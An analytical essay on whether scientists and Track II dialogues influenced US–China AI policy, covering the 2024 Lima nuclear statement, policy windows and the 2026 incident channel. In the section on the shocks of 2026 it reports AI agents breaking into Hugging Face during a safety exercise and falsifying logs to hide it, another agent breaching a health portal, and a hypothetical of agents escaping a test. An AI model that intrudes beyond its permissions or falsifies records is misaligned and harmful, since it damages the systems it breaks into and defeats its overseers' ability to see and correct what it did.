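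China spoke in favour of multilateral oversight at the same meeting. Yaqi Li, in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), calls this a reversal of the roles the two countries had played two years earlier. But only America changed its position, since China had also signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023.

Kratsios's rejection of international control did not, however, extend to testing models at home. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had agreements with more companies than under Biden. Biden's national security memorandum also remained in force for more than 16 months of Trump's term, until Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026.

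In his own order, signed three days earlier, Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release, and explicitly ruled out any compulsory licence. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, while NIST only has to be available for consultation. The federal government was still interested in dangerous models, but it had moved responsibility for them away from the office where safety researchers had gained some influence.

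### Whether dialogue participants and congressional advisers live in separate worlds

According to Li, researchers who meet Chinese colleagues in Track II dialogues have so little influence in Washington because they and the professionals who brief congressional committees on AI "operate in largely separate professional worlds". He gives no source for this claim, which he made as a recent graduate in a runner-up entry to an essay contest run by China Focus, a University of California San Diego publication.

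His supporting evidence is mostly about funding. Private foundations such as Berggruen, Minderoo and Open Philanthropy pay for the dialogues, while the think tanks that dominate AI policy in Washington depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. He also mentions a glossary of AI terms by Brookings and Tsinghua, which he considers more precise than anything the American government has produced. There is no procedure for getting its definitions to NIST. The gap between Track II participants and former officials in Kimmel's small poll also supports his argument.

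RAND does not fit this division, since it works for the government and has taken Open Philanthropy's money. Some individuals do not fit it either. Bengio and Russell testified to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, and Ryan Hass worked in the White House before taking part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, placed fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. These fellows did not take part in the dialogues, but they belonged to the same wider network and worked for the people the participants needed to reach.

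Li concedes that the two communities "share some personnel". Elsewhere in the essay he says that the researchers at IDAIS are the same people who advise their governments, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the communities are separate. Both statements could be true if a few prominent scientists move between the two groups and most other participants do not.

One could test this by comparing several years of guest lists with the names of congressional witnesses, though this would miss private briefings. Even a small overlap might be enough to influence policy. Suppose that only five of 100 American participants regularly brief Congress. They could still matter a great deal if they all advised the chair of the right committee. Among the Soviet scientists of the 1980s, one, Velikhov, could get Gorbachev's attention.

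The exceptions also show that contact with legislators is not enough to change policy. Bengio and Russell made their case to senators in person, but almost three years later Congress had not passed a law requiring safety tests for frontier models. Li wants Congress to invite more dialogue participants to give briefings, which would help if legislators had never heard the argument, but many had heard it and gave other goals higher priority.

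### Whether the gains were partisan or merely temporary

One explanation for the American reversal is that the experts persuaded only Democrats. An accusation by David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, gives this view some support. Fortune (2025) reported in November that he had accused Open Philanthropy of funding a global propaganda campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap could have many causes, so it does not show that a charity produced it. But the accusation does show that the network had a powerful enemy in the White House, which it had lacked under Biden.

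The other explanation is that a new president discards much of his predecessor's work, whoever advised on it. Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with dozens of others on the same day, so the revocation alone is weak evidence of what he thought of safety experts. American presidents also appoint about 4,000 people to government posts, many of whom leave when the president does. Most British civil servants stay when the government changes, which made it easier for the institute's staff to carry on under Labour.

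Britain's experience suggests that such gains can outlast a government. The institute survived a change of party and was renamed seven months later, when Labour was still in power and Trump had just returned to office. Pressure from Washington, or a wish to please it, explains the timing better than the British election does.

The measures that survived in the United States suggest that party mattered, but less than each measure's purpose. Trump's officials kept the institute and its agreements with companies, despite their connection to the safety network, and presented both as matters of security and standards. TIME had reported before Trump took office that many rank-and-file Republicans supported AI regulation that focused on national security. People in both parties shared the experts' fear that AI could help somebody build a biological weapon, but few Republicans shared their hopes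 for international oversight.

| What the experts gained | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | A permanent body with public money and its own staff | Labour kept it, renamed it and dropped its work on bias |
| Post of AI adviser to the prime minister | The prime minister's choice | Starmer gave it to Leung when Clifford left |
| British access to unreleased models | Promises by mostly American companies | The Trump administration blocked it for a time, and testing had resumed by October 2026 |
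| American reporting rule for large models | An executive order | Trump revoked it on his first day |
| American institute's testing agreements | Contracts between companies and a government body | The renamed centre signed more of them in 2026 |
| American support for international oversight | The president's policy | Kratsios rejected it at the UN |

The British institute also continued after individual experts left. Krueger returned to academia after six months, but the staff's combined experience with frontier AI grew from 150 to 168 years between November 2023 and January 2024. However, the institute did not control its access to American models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had stopped testers outside the United States from examining American frontier models. The institute kept its staff and budget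 but temporarily lost access to the models it most needed to test.

A law would have protected the American reporting rule better than an executive order, as the 1992 law on nuclear testing shows, but it would have been harder to get. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts have a 60% chance of getting an order and a 10% chance of getting a law, and that the order has a 20% chance of surviving each change of party in the White House, while the law has a 90% chance. After one change, the chance of having the order in force is 12%, compared with 9% for the law. After two changes, the chances are about 2% and 8%. Experts who expect dangerous systems within a few years might reasonably prefer the order.

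The two explanations are harder to separate than they seem. Biden used an executive order partly because a law would have needed Republican votes in the Senate, where most bills require 60 of the 100 members to overcome a filibuster. If the experts had persuaded more Republicans, Congress might have passed a law that Trump could not revoke by himself.

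## Whether unofficial talks produced the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and AI

Defenders of the dialogues have one good example of a gain that needed China's agreement, unlike the safety experts' gains in London and Washington. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, alongside an Asia-Pacific summit, and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Some participants in unofficial talks on military AI say those talks made the statement possible.

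### What the two presidents agreed

The presidents signed no joint document, and each government published its own summary. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) reports that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Chinese spokesperson used the same words in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Both texts add that the two countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The main Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one about military AI.

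The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, though it follows a passage on AI in all three texts. It does not define control or provide a way to verify it, and it covers only the decision to use the weapons. Suppose an AI system that monitors a country's radars and satellites reports that enemy missiles are on their way and recommends a strike. The president has eight minutes to decide and gives the order, knowing only what the system reported. The country has still kept its word, because a human made the decision.

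The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment, which also covers actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision. Relying on a warning that no human had checked would be hard to reconcile with that commitment.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters after the meeting that Washington and Beijing had never made such a statement. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he did not think anyone was about to give an AI control of nuclear weapons. He called the principle a good place to start, and said he had no assurance that Donald Trump would carry it on.

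### How the unofficial talks reached the subject

The longest-running of these dialogues is between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described its origins in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Brookings proposed the talks to the centre's well-connected chair, Fu Ying, at a forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October, and the two teams published nothing about it for several years.

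Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos explaining how it understood particular topics. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the memos on how AI systems fail were the most useful. They made it harder to argue that the other side did not understand the dangers and that safeguards were therefore pointless.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the dialogue. She tried to make it impossible to tell which country had caused an accident, so that neither team had to defend itself. The first attempt already included AI and nuclear use, and she was surprised that the participants could discuss it. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same team to see how an AI error in a conventional war could lead to escalation. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity specialist, recalled that almost everybody stressed the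 need to keep a human in the loop.

By April 2024, seven months before Lima, the two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, traces the presidents' agreement to the teams' glossary of AI terms. This seems doubtful, because they did not publish the glossary until August. The first six terms they discussed included autonomy and lethality but nothing specifically nuclear, and the teams compared their governments' definitions without trying to agree on shared ones.

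Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a parallel dialogue around 2020. Its participants were drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He told DefenseScoop that the two sides had talked past each other until they put their definitions in writing. They then worked on standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents. Before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials and was due to meet them again afterwards.

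### What the governments did

American officials did not need a dialogue to give them the idea. In February 2023 they included the commitment with Britain and France in a draft declaration on military AI. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) reports that they later removed it because it might have discouraged some countries from endorsing the declaration. Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports that Sullivan had also publicly suggested requiring a human in the loop for nuclear command and control.

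In November 2023 a Hong Kong newspaper reported that Biden and Xi were about to announce a ban on AI in the control of nuclear weapons. They announced no such ban at their summit in Woodside, California, but they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. One participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the summit's results without Track II. Biden gave a simpler reason at the time, saying that "every major leader wants to talk about the impact of artificial intelligence".

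The official talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They produced no joint statement, and the Chinese side used them to press for looser American limits on technology exports, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, later called the meeting "shambolic" in a Brookings podcast because the two sides had not agreed on an agenda. According to Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024), the talks probably did not deal with nuclear decisions.

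This counts somewhat against the dialogues. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare for Geneva. If that is right, the officials still arrived with different expectations after four and a half years of preparation by experts.

That September nearly 100 countries attended a conference on military AI in Seoul. Its final document called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons, in language close to that of the three Western allies. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China did not sign. In October Biden's national security memorandum on AI, which applied only to the United States, forbade using AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.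 A month later, in Lima, China accepted the narrower sentence.

### Who credits the dialogues

Shanahan makes the strongest claim. He told NPR, in the interview that KPBS carried, that the presidents' statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" in Track II talks on the subject. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team in the Brookings dialogue, was more careful. He said in January 2025 that the experts had agreed on the principle and that he was proud the presidents had then endorsed it, which shows that the experts agreed first but not that their agreement led to the statement.

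Sarah Beran's account of floating ideas in Track II only indirectly supports his claim. It shows that the Biden administration used Track II this way at least once, but her ideas were about resuming military talks, not AI or nuclear weapons.

The Chinese participants claim less for the talks. Xiao said that the dialogue had built understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by the Tsinghua centre, her colleague Sun Chenghao credits the two presidents with the consensus in the Lima statement. He calls Track II "an important supplementary channel" that can eventually support official talks. A Chinese scholar is unlikely to say that foreigners and professors led Xi to his position, so Sun's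 account is weak evidence against Shanahan's. American participants have the opposite incentive, because they need donors and officials to believe that the meetings are worthwhile.

Sullivan did not mention the unofficial talks when reporters asked him how China's position had changed. He said he could not speak for Beijing's decision-making, and that "we did not have this agreement at Woodside". His silence about the talks is weak evidence that they had no effect, because an official has little reason to share credit or give up deniability.

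### What would have happened without them

The American position is easier to judge. The United States would almost certainly have agreed to the Lima statement without the talks at Tsinghua, because it had already accepted a stricter rule, publicly proposed a version of that rule and put a related one into its own policy.

China is a harder case because the change was in its willingness to make a public statement alongside the United States. There is no sign that Xi had ever wanted AI to launch China's missiles. Under the pledge, a leader keeps a power that he would presumably want to keep anyway. A year before Lima, the former US official Joe Wang told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it.

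MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give the best sceptical reading in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They argue that there was no formal agreement and that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. In their account, each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in control, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Brookings published the article, although it runs one of the dialogues that could claim credit for the statement.

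But agreeing to the statement had drawbacks for Beijing. Sullivan told PBS that it took nearly a year to negotiate. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* explains that Chinese officials distrust American risk-reduction proposals, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. Agreeing with Washington would therefore expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. China may have had its own reasons to accept this by late 2024. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* suggests that Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats had shaken Beijing, but it cites the Lima statement itself as the sign of this, which makes the argument rather circular.

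The dialogues could have helped with the distrust. A Chinese official who wondered whether the American proposal was a trick could have asked a colleague at Tsinghua who had spent years discussing the subject with former American officials, and the colleague could have said that the Americans seemed to mean it. This is plausible, but nobody has published an account of such a conversation.

Even if the dialogues contributed to the statement, Shanahan's "only possible" is probably too strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the statement had a 40% chance with the dialogues and a 30% chance without them. The dialogues would have been useful, but in three-quarters of the cases where the presidents made the statement, they would have done so anyway. Shanahan's claim is right only if the chance without the dialogues was close to zero, which is hard to believe when the White House was itself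 pushing for the pledge.

### Whether the wording came from the experts

The published wordings allow a rough check on whether the official text took any unusual detail from the experts.

| Text | Wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French commitment (Breaking Defense) | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Information, decision and launch |
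| Sullivan's public suggestion (Deccan Herald) | "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment" | Most of the nuclear system |
| Brookings–Tsinghua, April 2024 (Brookings) | Humans must control and "be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Lima, November 2024 (White House) | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |

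The Lima sentence is closest to the experts' version. The Washington Times (2024) reported that as late as June 2024 the United States still wanted China to accept humans in the loop for nuclear command and control. The final text covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, where the unofficial teams had found common ground. This match is the best evidence that the dialogue contributed something specific.

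The phrase "decision to use nuclear weapons" is not very strong evidence that unofficial talks produced the statement. It is ordinary English, and two negotiators who kept deleting words until both could accept the text might well end up with it. Both countries may also want AI in other parts of the nuclear system, which would be reason enough to limit the pledge to the final decision. Sun considers a complete ban in those other parts unrealistic and thinks governments should consider the possible benefits.

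The idea may also have passed from government to the experts. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden before he led the American team, so he presumably knew of the commitment with Britain and France. The dialogue may have introduced Chinese experts to an existing American policy. Showing that the experts came up with the principle first would require a dated record of their early meetings.

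### How these participants differ from the IDAIS scientists

The best-known Americans in these talks, Kahl, Shanahan, Hass and David Edelman, already had access to officials when they joined because they had all worked in government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese official, also signed an IDAIS statement, so the two circles overlap. But most IDAIS participants are scientists who have not worked in government.

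Participants in the military dialogues are also less like-minded about AI. Lu doubts that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that equals or surpasses humans at most mental tasks. Xiao said that Chinese experts argue fiercely about this. A participant who thought superhuman AI was a fantasy could still worry that a faulty targeting program might start a war. The main belief the two teams shared was that neither country wanted an accidental war, and their governments believed that too.

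The IDAIS scientists are therefore closer to an expert community as Haas defines it. They also ask for much more, because their red lines would bind companies, whereas the Lima statement did not require either country to change a weapon, a budget or a law.

The case suggests that circles of well-connected former officials can help two governments word a restraint that both can already accept. That help is valuable, and Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that the pledge at least proved agreement on the subject was possible. But the case is weak evidence that like-minded scientists can make a government want something new.

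Even these circles could not get the governments to build on the pledge quickly. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI only as a general area for cooperation. The following May, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was still urging Trump to reaffirm the pledge and let working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

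## Whether the incidents of 2026 gave expert proposals a hearing

AI was a minor subject when Trump and Xi met in October 2025. Within a year they had agreed to hold talks on it and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Scientists and other Track II participants had already published similar ideas, so defenders of the dialogues could say that a crisis made the governments receptive and the experts had proposals ready. But AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, and those incidents might have moved the two governments without any help from experts.

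### Kingdon's account of policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy to explain why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. He concluded that three processes run largely independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because a statistic gets worse or an accident attracts attention. Specialists work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. Political conditions change, for instance when a new president takes office.

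A policy window is a short period in which a proposal's supporters can bring together a problem, a proposal and favorable politics. A new problem or a political change usually opens the window. A policy entrepreneur then has to attach a proposal to the problem and take it to someone who can adopt it. The window can close because nobody has a workable proposal, or because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they have done very little.

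Kingdon distinguished between the agenda, meaning the subjects officials take seriously, and the alternatives they choose from. Presidents and other prominent politicians mostly set the agenda, while academics, career officials and other specialists had more influence over the alternatives. A scientist who fails to make a president care about rogue AI agents might therefore still influence the president's response once an accident has made the problem seem important.

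Kingdon's model has two weaknesses here. He studied one country's domestic policy, whereas an agreement between Washington and Beijing needs a policy window in both capitals at once. The model is also easy to apply in hindsight, because any adopted policy must have had a problem, a proposal and some political support. The dates and origins of the proposals are therefore more informative than the presence of all three.

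Unlike accidents, summits can be predicted, so experts can have a draft ready for the next one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American and Chinese leaders had never before met so often in one year, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December.

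### The shocks of 2026

AI models became much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The British security institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks they could complete was doubling every five months, which is the kind of statistic Kingdon had in mind. In China, a May essay from CICIR, the think tank linked to the country's security ministry, cited Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a sign of how fast capabilities were advancing.

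In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the breach happened during a safety exercise and that the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

The IDAIS scientists probably saw these events as early versions of what they had warned about, since their Beijing red lines cover both cyberattacks and deception. Yann LeCun thought the year's incidents mainly reflected poor engineering. An official could agree with either view and still want to hear about the next break-in quickly, because a hospital that loses its computers is in trouble whatever the cause.

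An incident that crosses a border can also be mistaken for a deliberate attack, and this danger does not depend on any theory about AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had warned in May that one country might misread another's malfunctioning system this way. Suppose American AI agents escape a test and enter a Chinese power company's network. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States but cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. A message from Washington could help, particularly if it explained how to shut the agents out. But it might not be enough, because participants in the unofficial military dialogue had already found that neither side would believe the other's claim of an accident. The Americans would need to send some evidence with it.

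### From the May summit to the September agreement

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, the first direct talks between the two governments on AI safety in two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The announcement gave no details of the agenda. Bessent described the dialogue's purpose narrowly, as stopping powerful models from spreading "to non-state actors".

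The decision to talk came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot explain it. It also cannot explain Trump's executive order of 2 June on early access to new models. A more likely reason for both is the growing ability of models to carry out cyberattacks. The order relies on the Treasury and security agencies, as one would expect if the government mainly feared hackers.

Bessent had said in May that the talks might start within four to eight weeks, but the AI discussions that led to the September agreement took place about 18 weeks after the May summit. They were part of broader consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The mood beforehand was not especially friendly, with Bessent warning earlier in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026)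 reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

The American aim had grown by the time of the talks just before Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent concentrated there on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments announced the channel and the "super intelligence" dialogue after the visit.

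The United States and China each published their own text on their AI dialogue, which is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese version keeps "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they are otherwise almost identical. Another exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

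Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

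The threshold for sending an alert matters a great deal. Suppose AI agents intrude into 1,000 foreign systems in a year and cause serious harm in ten cases. If each government reported every intrusion by its own country's agents, staff would exchange nearly three messages a day and might overlook a serious case. If they waited for proof of serious harm, a victim such as a hospital would already have lost its computers. As of 17 November, the US and Chinese governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

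On 29 September, a few days after Xi left Washington, Trump and six technology chiefs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

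### Whether the November round took place

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent set out what he expected from the dialogue. According to the Treasury's prepared text, quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two countries would exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also mentioned the incident channel and said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

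Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. But the Chinese summary mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that the White House had not published a summary by the next day.

There was also no public sign by 20 November that the dialogue had held a separate session. The Board of Trade, another body the two presidents created in 2026, met on 13 November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised, since Bessent was in the room. If so, they met their deadline, but the presidents are unlikely to have compared methods for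 testing models.

Accounts differ on what the presidents agreed. Bessent told CNBC that they wanted humans involved in "any military decisions" an AI makes and did not want AI to be "autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's second phrase is narrower than his first because it covers only major actions, and the Chinese summary does not mention military AI. His remarks are weak evidence of a new commitment because they are an oral account from one side.

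BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, but neither the Chinese summary nor Bessent's account supports it. At a press conference the day after the summit, Trump said that the two countries could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His wording suggests that he had not already agreed to any. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

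### Which ideas the experts had published first

Most of what the governments adopted or discussed had appeared earlier in expert papers. At Ditchley in October 2023, the IDAIS scientists asked governments to track AI incidents and to require independent audits of developers. In Venice in September 2024, they proposed that national safety authorities work together on incident reporting. On 12 May 2026, just before Trump reached Beijing, Xiao suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Two days later, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation methods.

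| Element | Earlier expert proposal | What governments did in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | IDAIS, 2023 and 2024; Xiao and Cai, May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed on a channel in September | A threshold, named staff and a procedure after an alert |
| Shared testing practice | Xiao and Cai, May 2026 | Bessent said in November that he expected exchanges | A reported exchange |
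| Human control of AI | IDAIS red lines, March 2024 | Xi called for it in Shenzhen | A list of systems that nobody may build |
| Independent audits | IDAIS, October 2023 | Six companies accepted auditors in the White House accord | A legal requirement |
| International verification | IDAIS, September 2024 and July 2025 | No agreement | Everything |

These dates show that the experts did not simply adopt government policy after the fact, but not that any negotiator used their papers. Incident channels are also an old idea. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 they promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents. An American official asked to prevent a misunderstanding over runaway software could have thought of a hotline without reading a paper on AI.

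A rough calculation shows that the match is weak evidence that the papers mattered. If negotiators who had used expert papers had a 90% chance of including an incident channel, and others had a 75% chance, someone who began 50% confident that the papers mattered should become only about 55% confident. A match on an unusual detail would be much stronger evidence. If negotiators who had used a particular paper had a 30% chance of adopting its exact threshold for reporting, and others had only a 1% chance, the same person should become about 97% confident. The September agreement contains no threshold, so nobody can make this comparison yet.

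The proposals that governments took up were also the least demanding. Kingdon found that an idea was more likely to survive among specialists if it was technically feasible and they expected politicians and the public to accept it. A channel requires little of either country and leaves both free to build whatever they like. Binding red lines would restrict powerful companies, and somebody would have to check that they complied.

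Cai's essay suggests why China could accept the channel. She wrote that China would not agree to "being folded passively" into compliance rules that Washington had defined alone. A channel that either country can use to warn the other avoids this problem. Chinese officials may have found the channel easier to accept because scholars at home had already argued for it, but there is no public evidence that the officials read Cai's essay.

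Governments did not take up other expert proposals. Sun Chenghao, Xiao's colleague, suggested in May that China and the United States bring other nuclear powers, including Russia, into their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen the Chinese, Russian and American leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war "must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration would have been a natural place for Sun's idea, but the published reports of it don't mention AI.

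### Who had the leaders' ear

Neither government has said which scientists, if any, advised its negotiators. Bessent, a former hedge fund manager, was the most visible American in the talks. He and Secretary of State Marco Rubio sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. The Straits Times reports that a few days earlier their departments had helped draft new restrictions on technology exports to China.

Holding the September AI discussions within trade consultations may also have reduced the role of specialists. The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in 2024. Trade negotiators could easily have consulted such experts in 2026 without saying so, and a channel for incidents would be hard to design without them. Paul Triolo told VOA that such a channel would probably need some technical staff, who might work at the existing AI safety institutes. If they did, the safety researchers who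 lost influence in Washington after January 2025 could regain a little influence over policy.

In September Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, briefed members of Congress on the dangers of AI. The briefing is good evidence that the year's events made legislators more willing to listen to scientists. But the administration, not Congress, negotiated with China, and there is no sign that Hinton's briefing affected the terms.

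Company heads were closer to the president. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended both the Beijing and Washington summits, and six technology chiefs signed the White House accord. Laboratory leaders also made proposals. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

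As with the extinction statement of 2023, the companies' financial stake probably made their warnings more convincing. They had also built the agents involved, so they knew more about the incidents than anyone else. But Trump resisted the larger request. According to The Straits Times, he said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Beijing also rejected American calls for a slowdown.

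### Experts, incidents or companies

The strongest evidence for the experts' influence is that their proposals included incident reporting well before the break-in at Hugging Face. The two governments first agreed to talk about AI in general and later settled on a channel for incidents. One would expect that order if events had set the agenda and specialists had then supplied the options. But nobody has published an account of who carried the idea of an incident channel to Bessent or his Chinese counterparts. For 1986, historians can trace a proposal for nuclear test monitoring from American physicists through Velikhov to Gorbachev.

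Incidents explain the timing better. Between May and September, the two governments' stated purpose widened from keeping models away from terrorists and criminals to warning each other about accidents, and the most obvious event in between was the July break-in. But incidents alone do not explain why they chose this response instead of accusing each other of cyberattacks, as they often had before. Either someone persuaded them that a runaway system was a shared problem, or they reached that view themselves. Chinese analysts had at least been describing it that way since before the May summit.

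The incidents also did not move the two governments very far. A more dangerous model can look like a prize as well as a reason for caution, and the events of 2026 strengthened people who wanted to win, just as the Soviet atomic test of 1949 made American leaders want a bigger bomb. Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" on 20 November, at the same press conference where he raised the possibility of joint safeguards.

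The companies' influence is easiest to see in American domestic policy. The accord's external auditors resemble the outside evaluators that Amodei had asked for 17 days earlier. The Ditchley statement also proposed similar independent audits, but as a government requirement. Experts and companies may therefore both have contributed. An expert proposal may circulate for years before company leaders offer a voluntary version that a president who dislikes regulation can accept. Many people at the laboratories belong to the same network as the safety researchers, so it may be impossible to trace the idea to one group.

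Yet access did not always get company leaders what they wanted. Huang's firm would gain from selling more chips in China, and he had joined Trump at two summits with Xi. After Shenzhen, Bessent nevertheless confirmed that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Rediff reports. Huang's case suggests that attending a summit is weak evidence of influence, for scientists as well as executives.

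Experts probably helped make a shared response thinkable, and they may have helped shape it. The evidence that they changed what either government wanted is much weaker. Washington and Beijing each had a clear interest in not mistaking an accident for an attack, and neither gave up a model, a chip or a research programme to get the channel.

### How much the relationship allows

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that better proposals would have achieved much more. According to VOA, he thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that current relations can support. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

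His argument depends on how each side sees the race. If China were hopelessly behind, its leaders might welcome limits on the leading American systems, though Washington would have less reason to accept them. If the two were level and expected to stay so, both might prefer a truce. If one is slightly ahead, it fears losing its advantage, while the other fears being kept behind permanently. An agreement to pause then looks unfair to at least one of them, much as McNamara's offer on missile defence did to Kosygin.

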